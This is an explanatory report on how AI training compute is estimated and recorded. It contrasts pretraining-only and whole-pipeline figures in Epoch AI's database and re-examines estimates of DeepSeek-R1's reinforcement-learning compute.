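# Pretraining-only and whole-pipeline training compute in model databases and trend lines

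## What training compute measures and why the stages matter

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. People write these large counts of FLOP in powers of ten, so 1e25 means a one followed by 25 zeros. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 1e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models.

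Analysts track training compute because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because it lets them compare systems that differ in size, design and date. Databases list one figure per model, charts of AI progress plot it, and some laws use it to determine which models are subject to extra requirements. But developers train modern language models in several stages, and the figure can cover all the stages or only some.

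### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Pretraining sets most of them. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token; the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full record of this process for six openly released models. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and this stage took most of the compute.

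Mid-training continues the same next-token task on more selective data, often with longer documents. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe three changes that tend to occur together: developers shift the data toward curated or synthetic material, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a standard definition" and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

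Mid-training also varies widely in size. Based on token counts that Mo and colleagues collected, it added about 0.8% to the pretraining tokens of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and about 17% to those of Apple's foundation model. Developers usually count it with pretraining, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) do in *Olmo 3* for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. That seems sensible because the objective is the same, but it can noticeably change the pretraining figure, which would be about 11% lower for the largest K2 model without its 1.9 trillion mid-training tokens.

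Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after that and before release. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token method but changes the data to demonstrations, which are tasks paired with answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts. A checker scores each attempt, for example by running the code against tests, and the training program moves the weights toward the attempts that scored well. The K2 Team trained five RL experts from one mid-trained model, for search, tool use and other domains, merged their weights into one model within minutes, and then fine-tuned that model a last time to fix its remaining weaknesses. Ettinger and colleagues added preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, between supervised fine-tuning and RL.

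### Counting operations and counting machine time

There are two main ways to estimate the compute of a pretraining run, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both. The more direct one counts operations from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per weight and token. To make a prediction, the program uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. To learn from the error, it calculates at every layer how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of those calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, which adds 4 more.

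The formula counts only active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many sub-networks, and the remaining weights are not used for that token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

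6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2e25 FLOP

The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes to useful training work. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page for the database, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough detail, since a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilization.

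Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 1e15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, the example model would need 8.3 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), or about 17 days on 20,000 chips. At 30% utilization, it would need 11.1 million GPU-hours, but its training compute would still be 1.2e25 FLOP. GPU-hours measure machine time, so converting them into operations requires a chip speed and a utilization rate.

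DeepSeek published enough detail about V3 for outsiders to try both methods. The formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on H800 chips, which are export versions of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Dividing the operation count by the GPU time gives about 3.4e14 operations per chip per second. That is 34% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit, and an analyst who had only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have estimated 7.7e24 FLOP, more than double the operation count.

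Lost time creates another gap. Ettinger and colleagues measured 1,960 tokens per second per GPU for their 32-billion-parameter model, at about 41% utilization. At that speed, pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 GPU-hours. The run used about 980,000 because the elapsed time includes crashes, restarts and slower periods. Roughly a fifth of the GPU time therefore added nothing to the compute that the formula counts.

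The formula undercounts compute on long text. When DeepSeek extended V3's context, it used 0.8% as many tokens as in pretraining but 4.5% as many GPU-hours. This is partly because a model relates each token to the tokens before it, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, which the factor of six ignores. Lower utilization may also explain some of the difference, but the published hours are not detailed enough to tell.

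Both methods are even harder to apply to RL, because its compute includes generating tokens, scoring them and updating the weights. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts about 2 operations per parameter for each generated token. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) lists the scoring and weight updates separately.

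When developers disclose neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. Benchmark scores reflect every stage of training, so these estimates cannot cleanly separate pretraining compute from the compute used in later training.

### What the figure leaves out

Training compute covers the run or runs that produced the released model, but not the earlier experiments, which can use much more compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year, though Epoch AI has since reported the same pattern at other laboratories.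 DeepSeek's often-repeated cost of $5.576 million for V3 also excludes earlier research and test runs.

In post-training, experiments are hard to separate from the final run. Ettinger and colleagues did not know beforehand which learning rate would work best for supervised fine-tuning, so they tried four in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. A strict count would include only the runs whose weights went into the released model, while a developer totaling its post-training compute might well include all four. Synthetic data raises a similar problem. The K2 Team's pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text, but the compute other models used to write it is not part of the K2 models' training compute.

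Training compute also excludes the compute used to serve users. The example model uses about 2 operations per active parameter, or 2e11 FLOP, to generate each token. After 60 trillion tokens, serving would have used as much compute as training, and the training figure would still be 1.2e25 FLOP.

### The ratio between the two figures

A pretraining-only figure counts pretraining, normally with mid-training included, and nothing after it. A whole-pipeline figure adds all the post-training of the released model. The post-training ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, so:

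whole-pipeline figure = pretraining-only figure × (1 + r)

Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which every factor of ten (an order of magnitude) takes up the same distance. Multiplying a figure by 1 + r therefore moves its point up by log₁₀(1 + r), whatever the model's size. The numbers for the example model are as follows.

| Post-training ratio r | Share of total, r/(1 + r) | Whole-pipeline figure | Upward shift, in orders of magnitude |
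|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.21e25 FLOP | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.32e25 FLOP | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.44e25 FLOP | 0.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.4e25 FLOP | 0.30 |

The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, r, is easy to confuse with post-training's share of the total. If a developer uses 20% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, r is 0.2 and post-training makes up 17% of the total. If post-training makes up 20% of the total, r is 0.25. The difference hardly matters when r is 0.01, but when the two stages use equal compute, r is 1 and the share is one half.

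For a long time, the difference between pretraining-only and whole-pipeline compute was too small to matter. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, against about 2.8 million for pretraining and context extension. That puts r at roughly 0.002 in machine time, so counting post-training would move V3's point by less than a thousandth of an order of magnitude. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". Cost is not quite the same as operations, but if the two roughly track each other, r at this developer grew more than fiftyfold in twelve months.

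Even so, a shift of 0.04 or 0.08 is small compared with the uncertainty in most of these estimates. The tightest confidence label in Epoch AI's database, "Confident", means a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, or about half an order of magnitude. Post-training would have to use twice as much compute as pretraining to move a point outside that interval. But estimation errors go both ways and partly cancel across many models, while omitting post-training always makes the figure too low.

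If r were the same for every model, adding post-training compute would raise every point on a chart by the same distance. The order of the models and the slope of the trend would not change, and only comparisons with a fixed line, such as a legal threshold, could change. In practice, r varies widely between models and has been rising, so adding post-training compute can also change rankings and growth rates.

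It therefore matters whether trackers record compute for pretraining alone or for the whole pipeline, and Epoch AI's documentation has varied on this. Its 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* defines training compute as "pretrain + finetune", while the *Estimation* page gives fine-tuning its own column. Which of the two figures do the entries for the leading models contain, and which rankings, legal classifications and growth rates would change if they contained the other?

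## Epoch AI's database: the written rule and the recorded figures

Most charts of AI progress draw on the column headed "Training compute (FLOP)". *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's columns, keeps the 2024 definition of total training compute, "i.e. pretrain + finetune", which covers the whole pipeline. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which gives fine-tuning its own column, also describes the figure as a total that includes pretraining and any pretrained base model.

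### Two readings of one column

These instructions can be read in two ways. Suppose a developer spends 1.2e25 FLOP on pretraining and 2.4e24 on post-training, so that r is 0.2. On the inclusive reading, the training compute column holds 1.44e25 and the fine-tuning column repeats the 2.4e24 already in that total, so adding the columns counts post-training twice and gives 1.68e25. On the exclusive reading, the training compute column holds only the 1.2e25, so a user who doesn't add the fine-tuning column misses a sixth of the total.

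The overlap may exist because Epoch AI added the fine-tuning column only in late 2023. Until then, a single column held all training compute, and the "pretrain + finetune" wording may date from that period.

The downloadable files do not make clear whether the main compute column includes fine-tuning. The copy of the frontier-model file on the data-sharing site DataHub has a column named "Total compute - (base + finetune)". If the dash is a minus sign, the column checks whether anything remains after subtracting both parts from the total, which fits a total that includes fine-tuning. But DataHub describes the column as a sum, and a separate column for the sum would make more sense if the main column excluded fine-tuning.

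RL compute is also hard to classify. Epoch AI treats training as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it clearly uses a pretrained model in a distinct phase. RL on a finished base model meets the second criterion, so it seems to belong in the fine-tuning column. But the files that DataHub copied in March 2026 also have a "Post-training compute (FLOP)" column, which *Records* does not list. An analyst with a figure for RL could plausibly enter it in any of the three columns.

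Even a strictly inclusive figure could miss part of the compute used in RL. The definition lets analysts calculate compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps that determine how to adjust the weights. Every token in pretraining goes through such an update, but in RL the model first generates rollouts, and a count of updates omits that compute. If each generated token takes 2 operations per parameter and each token used in an update takes 6, generation makes up a quarter of the total when the developer trains on every rollout, and 40% when it discards half of them. GPU-hours would normally include generation.

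### What the documentation's own example contains

*Records* illustrates most columns with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023. The notes for its compute figure give two calculations. One multiplies 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips by their peak speed and 40% utilization, for 7.7e23 FLOP. The other is the operation count:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4e23 FLOP

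The entry uses 8.1e23, midway between them. Both calculations start from pretraining inputs and leave out the fine-tuning Meta did to turn Llama 2 into a chat model. The example also leaves the fine-tuning cell empty.

This is defensible for the Llama 2 70B row, because Meta released the base model as well as the chat model, and pretraining is the whole pipeline for the base model. The same defence does not apply to a model that the public can use only in its post-trained form.

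The training time column has a much clearer rule. Epoch AI says it covers all phases, "such as pre-training, post-training, RL, SFT, etc." (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). Yet the Llama 2 example again seems to include only pretraining. It lists 1,728 hours on 1,000 chips, or 1.728 million GPU-hours, which is within half a percent of the pretraining hours in the compute notes. The chip count looks rounded, and the rounding could hide a little post-training. The example utilization, 0.4192, also matches the value calculated from 8.1e23 FLOP, the pretraining GPU-hours and the chip's peak speed.

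The omission hardly mattered for a model of that period. If fine-tuning used 1% as much compute as pretraining, adding it would raise the entry from 8.1e23 to about 8.2e23, a smaller change than the existing 9% difference between the two methods. If post-training used as much compute as pretraining, the correct total would be 1.6e24. Comparing the two methods would not reveal the error, because both would count only pretraining compute and would still agree.

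The time and compute columns also differ when a developer fine-tunes a model that someone else has published. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute but excludes its training time. If a company fine-tuned Llama 2 70B for two days, its entry would list at least 8.1e23 FLOP of compute but only 48 hours of training time. Dividing compute by time would therefore greatly overstate the speed of the company's hardware.

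### How many entries separate the stages

In late 2026, Epoch AI's database listed training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) and fine-tuning compute for 260 (7%). Even if all 260 also had a training compute figure, 82% of the models with that figure would have no separate one for fine-tuning. An empty fine-tuning cell could mean that the model wasn't fine-tuned, that nobody outside the developer knows how much compute fine-tuning used, or that the main figure already includes it.

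The fine-tuning column has also nearly stopped growing. In *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a data-cleaning report for a University of Calgary course, Malik (2026) counted the filled cells in the March 2026 download. The download listed 3,237 models, of which 1,379 had a training compute figure and 259 had a fine-tuning figure. By late 2026 the database had gained 494 models and 50 training compute figures, but only one fine-tuning figure. The post-training column that *Records* leaves out had one entry in March.

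Most of this gap probably exists because developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. The instructions are also out of date on RL. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists revisions to the documentation in June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and none of them concerns how to count post-training or RL compute.

In practice, what a figure covers depends on how it was obtained, so the column for the estimation method is a more useful guide than the definition. A count from parameters and tokens covers pretraining, plus mid-training if the token total includes it. An estimate from chips and time covers whatever happened during that time. A figure that the developer announced, such as the 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2, covers whatever the developer chose to count.

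### What the confidence labels cover

About 95% of the records carry a confidence label. Until 2024 the labels described how many assumptions an estimate needed. Since then Epoch AI has defined them as 90% intervals of half, one, and one and a half orders of magnitude. If the recorded figure covers only pretraining, the whole-pipeline figure falls outside the interval only when 1 + r exceeds the interval's width.

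| Label | 90% interval, in either direction | Post-training ratio needed to leave it | Post-training's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | About 30 | 97% |

By this test, an r of 0.2 or even 1 is too small to matter for a single model. But Epoch AI's confidence labels are a poor guide to this error. Epoch AI marks a record "Confident" when the developer reports compute, model size and dataset size directly, on the grounds that this leaves little room for error. A model could still get a "Confident" record if its developer published the parameter count and pretraining tokens but nothing about RL. The label would fairly describe how well Epoch AI knew the pretraining compute, but its margin of error would not allow for the RL compute left out of the calculation.

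The best records are also far more precise than a factor of three. The two estimates for Llama 2 70B differ by 9%, and if that is typical of well-documented models, an r of 0.2 would be a larger error than the rest of the estimate's error. The same r would be negligible for a "Speculative" record such as GPT-4's, which relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

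When a developer discloses too little for either of the usual methods, Epoch AI may infer compute from test results. It collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, which are sets of exam-style questions, for models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the undocumented model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models score higher with the same compute, so it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

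The two axes measure different things. Compute for a reference model such as Llama 3.1 405B is calculated from its parameters and training tokens, so it measures pretraining, but the model's score is taken after post-training. The curve therefore reflects an ordinary amount of post-training, and any gain beyond that looks like extra pretraining.

In a hypothetical example, reference models score 60% at 1e25 FLOP and 70% at 1e26. A developer pretrains a model with 2e25 FLOP, which corresponds to a score of about 63% on the curve. RL using another 2e24 FLOP raises the score to 70%, so the compute estimate from the curve is 1e26. The pretraining-only figure is 2e25 and the whole-pipeline figure is 2.2e25, so the estimate is about five times too high under either definition. A model with unusually weak post-training would get an estimate that is too low.

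Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, against a true figure of 1.0e24, while the estimate for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low. But the named test models, which also include Alibaba's Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 72B, all predate the spread of reasoning models, so the test gives little idea of how large the error would be after heavy RL.

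Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without additional training. Epoch AI also declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model released later than the others, because progress in algorithms would have made the result too high. Both decisions seem right, but the same objection applies to any recent model with much better post-training than the reference group, whether or not its developer calls it a reasoning model.

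### What the figures for the leading models cover

Epoch AI has published an estimate or classification for four of the models most relevant here. The table combines Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP with its separate estimates for Grok 4. Grok 3 and Grok 4 come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and o3 is the successor to o1.

| Model | Epoch AI's figure | Basis | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
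| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 FLOP | Apparently benchmark scores | No definite set, since every stage affects the scores |
| o3 | None, but probably above 1e25 | Its likely base model and OpenAI's computing resources | No stage has a number |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 FLOP | Apparently training time, hardware and xAI's statements | Whatever the training time includes, with no split |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 FLOP | Grok 3's resources, scaled up | Training as a whole, with no split |

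The GPT-4.5 figure is the hardest to interpret. It is listed after Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in a group introduced as having compute estimated from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending, however, it based the GPT-4.5 estimate on the size of the computing cluster and the length of the training run, because it had better evidence for those than for the number of operations. A compute estimate made that way would cover the months of the run. The benchmark-based figure isn't limited to a particular period of training, so adding a separate estimate for RL could count some of RL's effect twice.

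Epoch AI classifies o3 as above 1e25 FLOP mostly because of an earlier model, GPT-4o. It estimates that GPT-4o's compute exceeded that threshold and reasons that OpenAI probably built its reasoning models on something at least as capable. This supports the claim that o3's total compute is above 1e25 FLOP, but it doesn't help estimate the size of o3's RL stage.

The two Grok figures come closest to the written definition, at least in intent. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute from what it knew about Grok 3's training resources and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled them up. It warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. The result is a single figure that doesn't separate pretraining operations from RL operations. Epoch AI still calls Grok 4 the largest known training run, so this combined figure is now the largest in the database.

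GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are not in the list of models above 1e25 FLOP. In an article arguing that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI conceded that training compute is "hard to pin down". For example, it wrote that if a large model generates synthetic training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total might arguably include the compute used to train the larger model. A total could also include the compute used to generate the data, which has its own column in DataHub's copy of the frontier file.

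DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by applying RL to V3's base model. Under Epoch AI's rule on base models, a compute figure for R1 should include V3's pretraining, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP. Whether the figure should also include the RL depends on how one reads the definition. Epoch AI has complained that public discussion of R1 often confused pretraining with RL.

### The frontier flag

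The choice of what to count also affects which models Epoch AI labels "frontier", because the label goes to models that ranked near the top by training compute when they were released. The cutoff has varied. Epoch AI's documentation overview, *Data on AI Models* (2025), listed it as the top 10 in June 2026, and so did Epoch AI's main data page in July. By October, Epoch AI had changed the cutoff on the main data page to the top 5.

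The number of models flagged as frontier hardly changed. Malik found 137 in the March 2026 data, and *Records* later counted 138 under the top-5 definition. If Epoch AI had applied a stricter cutoff to the whole history, the number should have fallen sharply. Either the existing flags still follow the older rule, or Epoch AI had been using the top-5 rule for some time without updating the description.

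Under either cutoff, a model can gain or lose the label because of a fairly small r. In Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, two models share fifth place at 5.0e25, and the next models are at 3.8e25. One of those would reach fifth place with an r of about 0.32 if the figures above it stayed the same. A model with no figure, like o3, cannot appear in a ranking by compute, however much RL went into it. These differences can also affect estimated growth rates, because analysts who fit a growth rate to frontier models use the ranking to decide which models to include.

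### How others describe the data

Epoch AI says that its research is cited by the UK government and the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Readers who see its figures elsewhere may get less explanation than the database provides. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) plots Epoch AI's estimates in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ floating-point operations). The accompanying text explains what a floating-point operation is and why large datasets and complex models require more of them. It describes a single "training phase" in which a model processes data and adjusts its parameters, and notes that the estimates carry some uncertainty. It does not mention pretraining, fine-tuning or RL, so a reader would naturally assume that each point covers all of a model's training.

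DataHub describes the column as "total training compute", which repeats Epoch AI's definition without the part about pretraining and fine-tuning. *Data Dictionary*, the documentation of a small public project that downloaded the data in May 2026, describes the column in two different ways. Its table of columns calls the figure "total training FLOP", but the definition further down limits it to operations "during pretraining". The first description matches Epoch AI's written rule, and the second matches the calculation for Llama 2 70B.

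## DeepSeek-R1 and other models that disclose their post-training

DeepSeek has disclosed more about R1's post-training than most developers disclose about their models. It published the machine time for the main runs, the number of training steps and the number of rollouts per step. Outsiders can therefore estimate the post-training ratio, r, both from machine time and from an operation count, and compare the results. A few other developers have disclosed some of this information.

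### Counting the operations in reinforcement learning

RL adds about 2 FLOP per active parameter for generating each token to the usual 6 for running it through the model again and updating the weights. If the developer trains on every rollout, then:

RL compute ≈ (2 + 6) × active parameters × generated tokens + scoring

The compute needed to score a rollout depends on the checker. Comparing a final answer with the correct one, or running code against tests, takes almost no GPU compute. A reward model, which is a language model trained to grade answers, uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek used both methods. One of R1's reward models has the same architecture as R1, so grading a rollout with it raises the total from 8 to about 10 FLOP per parameter per token. But DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's final RL stage, so they probably added little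 compute overall.

Scoring takes a larger share of compute when the grader is larger than the model in training. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model grades a 3-billion-parameter model, scoring takes about 4.7 FLOP per token for each parameter of the smaller model, and the share of compute that goes to weight updates falls from 75% to 47%. Wilhelm used logged token counts for models of these sizes and calculated that updates took about 72% of the compute in the best runs with rule-based rewards and about 44% with the reward model. These shares are slightly lower than 75% and 47% partly because the runs trained small add-on weights instead of the whole model.

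The factor of 8 is closer to a minimum than an average. R1's training system also ran each rollout through a frozen earlier copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far. This adds another 2 FLOP per parameter, and long rollouts add further compute for attention.

A tracker also has to decide how to count rollouts that the developer generates and then discards. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. This makes RL heavy on generation, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group provides no training signal, and a developer may drop it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a related filter, which leaves low-scoring rollouts out of the update if the model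 has changed too much since generating them.

Discarded rollouts should count toward training compute because they are part of the final run, and the developer had to generate them to know which to drop. It is harder to decide whether to count an entire RL run when the developer uses the resulting model to write training data and then discards its weights, as DeepSeek did when training R1.

### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently

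GPU-hours are often the only figure a developer publishes for RL. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis of two Chinese developers, converts them into operations by assuming hardware utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5–20% for RL.

Generation is the main reason for the difference. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it loads a set of weights from memory. When a model writes an answer, it has to finish each token before starting the next. The chip reads the weights again at every step and does little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Developers generate many rollouts in parallel to reduce this idle time, but the rollouts differ in length, and a few long ones can delay the end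 of a batch.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several measures against such delays. DeepSeek drafted several tokens ahead to finish the longest rollouts sooner. It ran the rule-based checks alongside generation because they are slow, though they need no model in the chips' memory. It also swapped models in and out of that memory between phases, which takes time but adds nothing to the operation count.

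The 5–20% range is an assumption, and Denain and Wu are not consistent about it. The appendix to the same article gives 1–10% for RL. For the same GPU-hours, the 5–20% range implies twice as many operations as the appendix's range at the top and five times as many at the bottom.

A post-training ratio in GPU-hours therefore usually overstates the ratio in operations. The conversion is:

r in FLOP ≈ r in GPU-hours × (RL utilization ÷ pretraining utilization)

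If a developer spent equal machine time on RL at 10% utilization and pretraining at 30%, it would perform a third as many operations in RL as in pretraining. This assumes that both stages use the same type of chip with the same peak speed.

### The first estimate for DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described the method but not the compute. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI shortly afterwards, estimated the RL from the published details and from DeepSeek's earlier work. His estimate covers R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to V3's base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. He multiplied five quantities:

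- 8,000 training steps, which he read off the paper's charts
- 1,024 questions per step, from DeepSeek's earlier work
- 64 rollouts per question, also from the earlier work
- 4,000 tokens per rollout on average, from another chart
- 8 FLOP for each of 37 billion active parameters

The first four give 2.1 trillion generated tokens. At 37 billion parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6.2e23 FLOP, or 5.9e23 if the token count is rounded to 2 trillion. Both are within a few percent of his published 6.1e23. V3's pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP, so r is 0.19. Epoch AI later rounded this to 20% and used it as one clue to the scale of OpenAI's o1.

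Erdil got the factor of 8 from 4 + 4 rather than the usual 2 + 6. He allowed 4 FLOP for generation, because V3's attention mechanism does unusually heavy arithmetic on long text, and 4 for computing the weight changes. He assumed that the training program could reuse the calculations from generation instead of running the rollout through the model again. If it had to run the rollout again, his method would give a factor of 10 and raise the estimate by a quarter, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of rollouts.

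He called the batch size the largest source of doubt and said that 512 questions per step was quite plausible, which would have halved his estimate. He also expected a second RL phase, for the final R1 model, that might cost as much as the first. Since the smaller estimate and the extra phase would partly or fully offset each other, he settled on about $1 million for all the training from V3 to R1, and thought this figure was equally likely to be too high or too low.

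### What DeepSeek disclosed later

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes the missing numbers. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, which comes to 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours and R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $294,000, less than a third of Erdil's estimate.

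The batch size explains most of the gap. DeepSeek used far fewer questions per step than Erdil assumed, and fewer rollouts for each one.

| R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | About 500,000, from $1 million at $2 an hour | 101,000 |

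He overestimated the number of rollouts by a factor of almost 100, but got the duration nearly right. He calculated that generation would take seven or eight days, and the run took a little over eight, though on a quarter as many chips as he assumed. The close match was partly luck, because DeepSeek generated the rollouts for 16 steps at a time, while he assumed a new round of generation at every step.

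The GPU-hours show that 6e23 FLOP cannot be right. An H800 can perform at most 9.89e14 16-bit operations per second, so 147,000 GPU-hours at full speed would give:

147,000 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 = 5.2e23 FLOP

Erdil's figure of 6.1e23 is higher than that, even though it covers only the R1-Zero run, for which the ceiling is 3.6e23. DeepSeek may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, as it did for much of V3's training. That would double the ceiling to 7.2e23, but Erdil's figure would still require 85% utilization, and DeepSeek achieved about 17% of the 8-bit peak in pretraining.

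More realistic utilization rates give much lower totals. The table applies them to all 147,000 GPU-hours, using the 16-bit peak.

| Utilization | Compute | Ratio to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2e21 FLOP | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2.6e22 FLOP | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2e22 FLOP | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1.0e23 FLOP | 3.2% |
| 100% (the ceiling) | 5.2e23 FLOP | 16% |

At 5–20% utilization, r is between 0.8% and 3.2%, not 20%. In machine time it is 5.5%, because pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours.

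An operation count for R1-Zero supports the lower part of this range. If its 5.3 million rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, the model generated about 43 billion tokens, and at 8 FLOP per parameter per token the run took 1.3e22 FLOP. That is 3.5% of what the chips could have done in 101,000 chip-hours. Adding the pass through the frozen copy and Erdil's allowance for attention raises the count to 12 FLOP per parameter per token and the implied utilization to about 5%.

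The average rollout length is a guess, but DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached the cap, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, about a tenth of Erdil's 2 trillion. DeepSeek also says that the run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but it lists only about 80,000 for the reasoning tasks. If the smaller number is right, there were even fewer rollouts.

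So the first estimate no longer holds, and neither does the 20% ratio that Epoch AI derived from it. Erdil's broader conclusion, that RL cost far less than pretraining, holds up better. He was rebutting the suspicion that DeepSeek had concealed a much more expensive training process. The disclosed cost is also consistent with an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote soon after R1's release. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, he called RL spending small "for all players" and gave $0.1 million and $1 million as examples.

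The correction makes a small adjustment to R1's database entry negligible. Lowering r from 20% to 3.2% would reduce the whole-pipeline figure from about 3.9e24 to 3.4e24 FLOP, which is 0.01 rather than 0.08 orders of magnitude above the pretraining-only figure. Even so, the work on R1 took 29 times as many GPU-hours as V3's post-training.

### Which of R1's runs count

The 147,000 GPU-hours cover several runs, and the released R1 model inherited weights from only some of them. DeepSeek first had R1-Zero write examples of reasoning, which human annotators and V3 made more readable. It fine-tuned V3's base model on those examples and applied RL. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples for writing, translation and other tasks. DeepSeek then went back to V3's base model, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 samples and finished with 1,700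 steps of RL.

R1's weights therefore come from V3's base model and the last two stages. R1-Zero and the first RL stage contributed only text. A tracker that counts only runs whose weights ended up in the released model would leave out R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours and part of R1's 41,000, which appear to include the first RL stage. Measured in GPU-hours, r would then be at most 1.5% instead of 5.5%.

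The last round of fine-tuning used 800,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Two or three passes over them took between 1.9e21 and 2.9e21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

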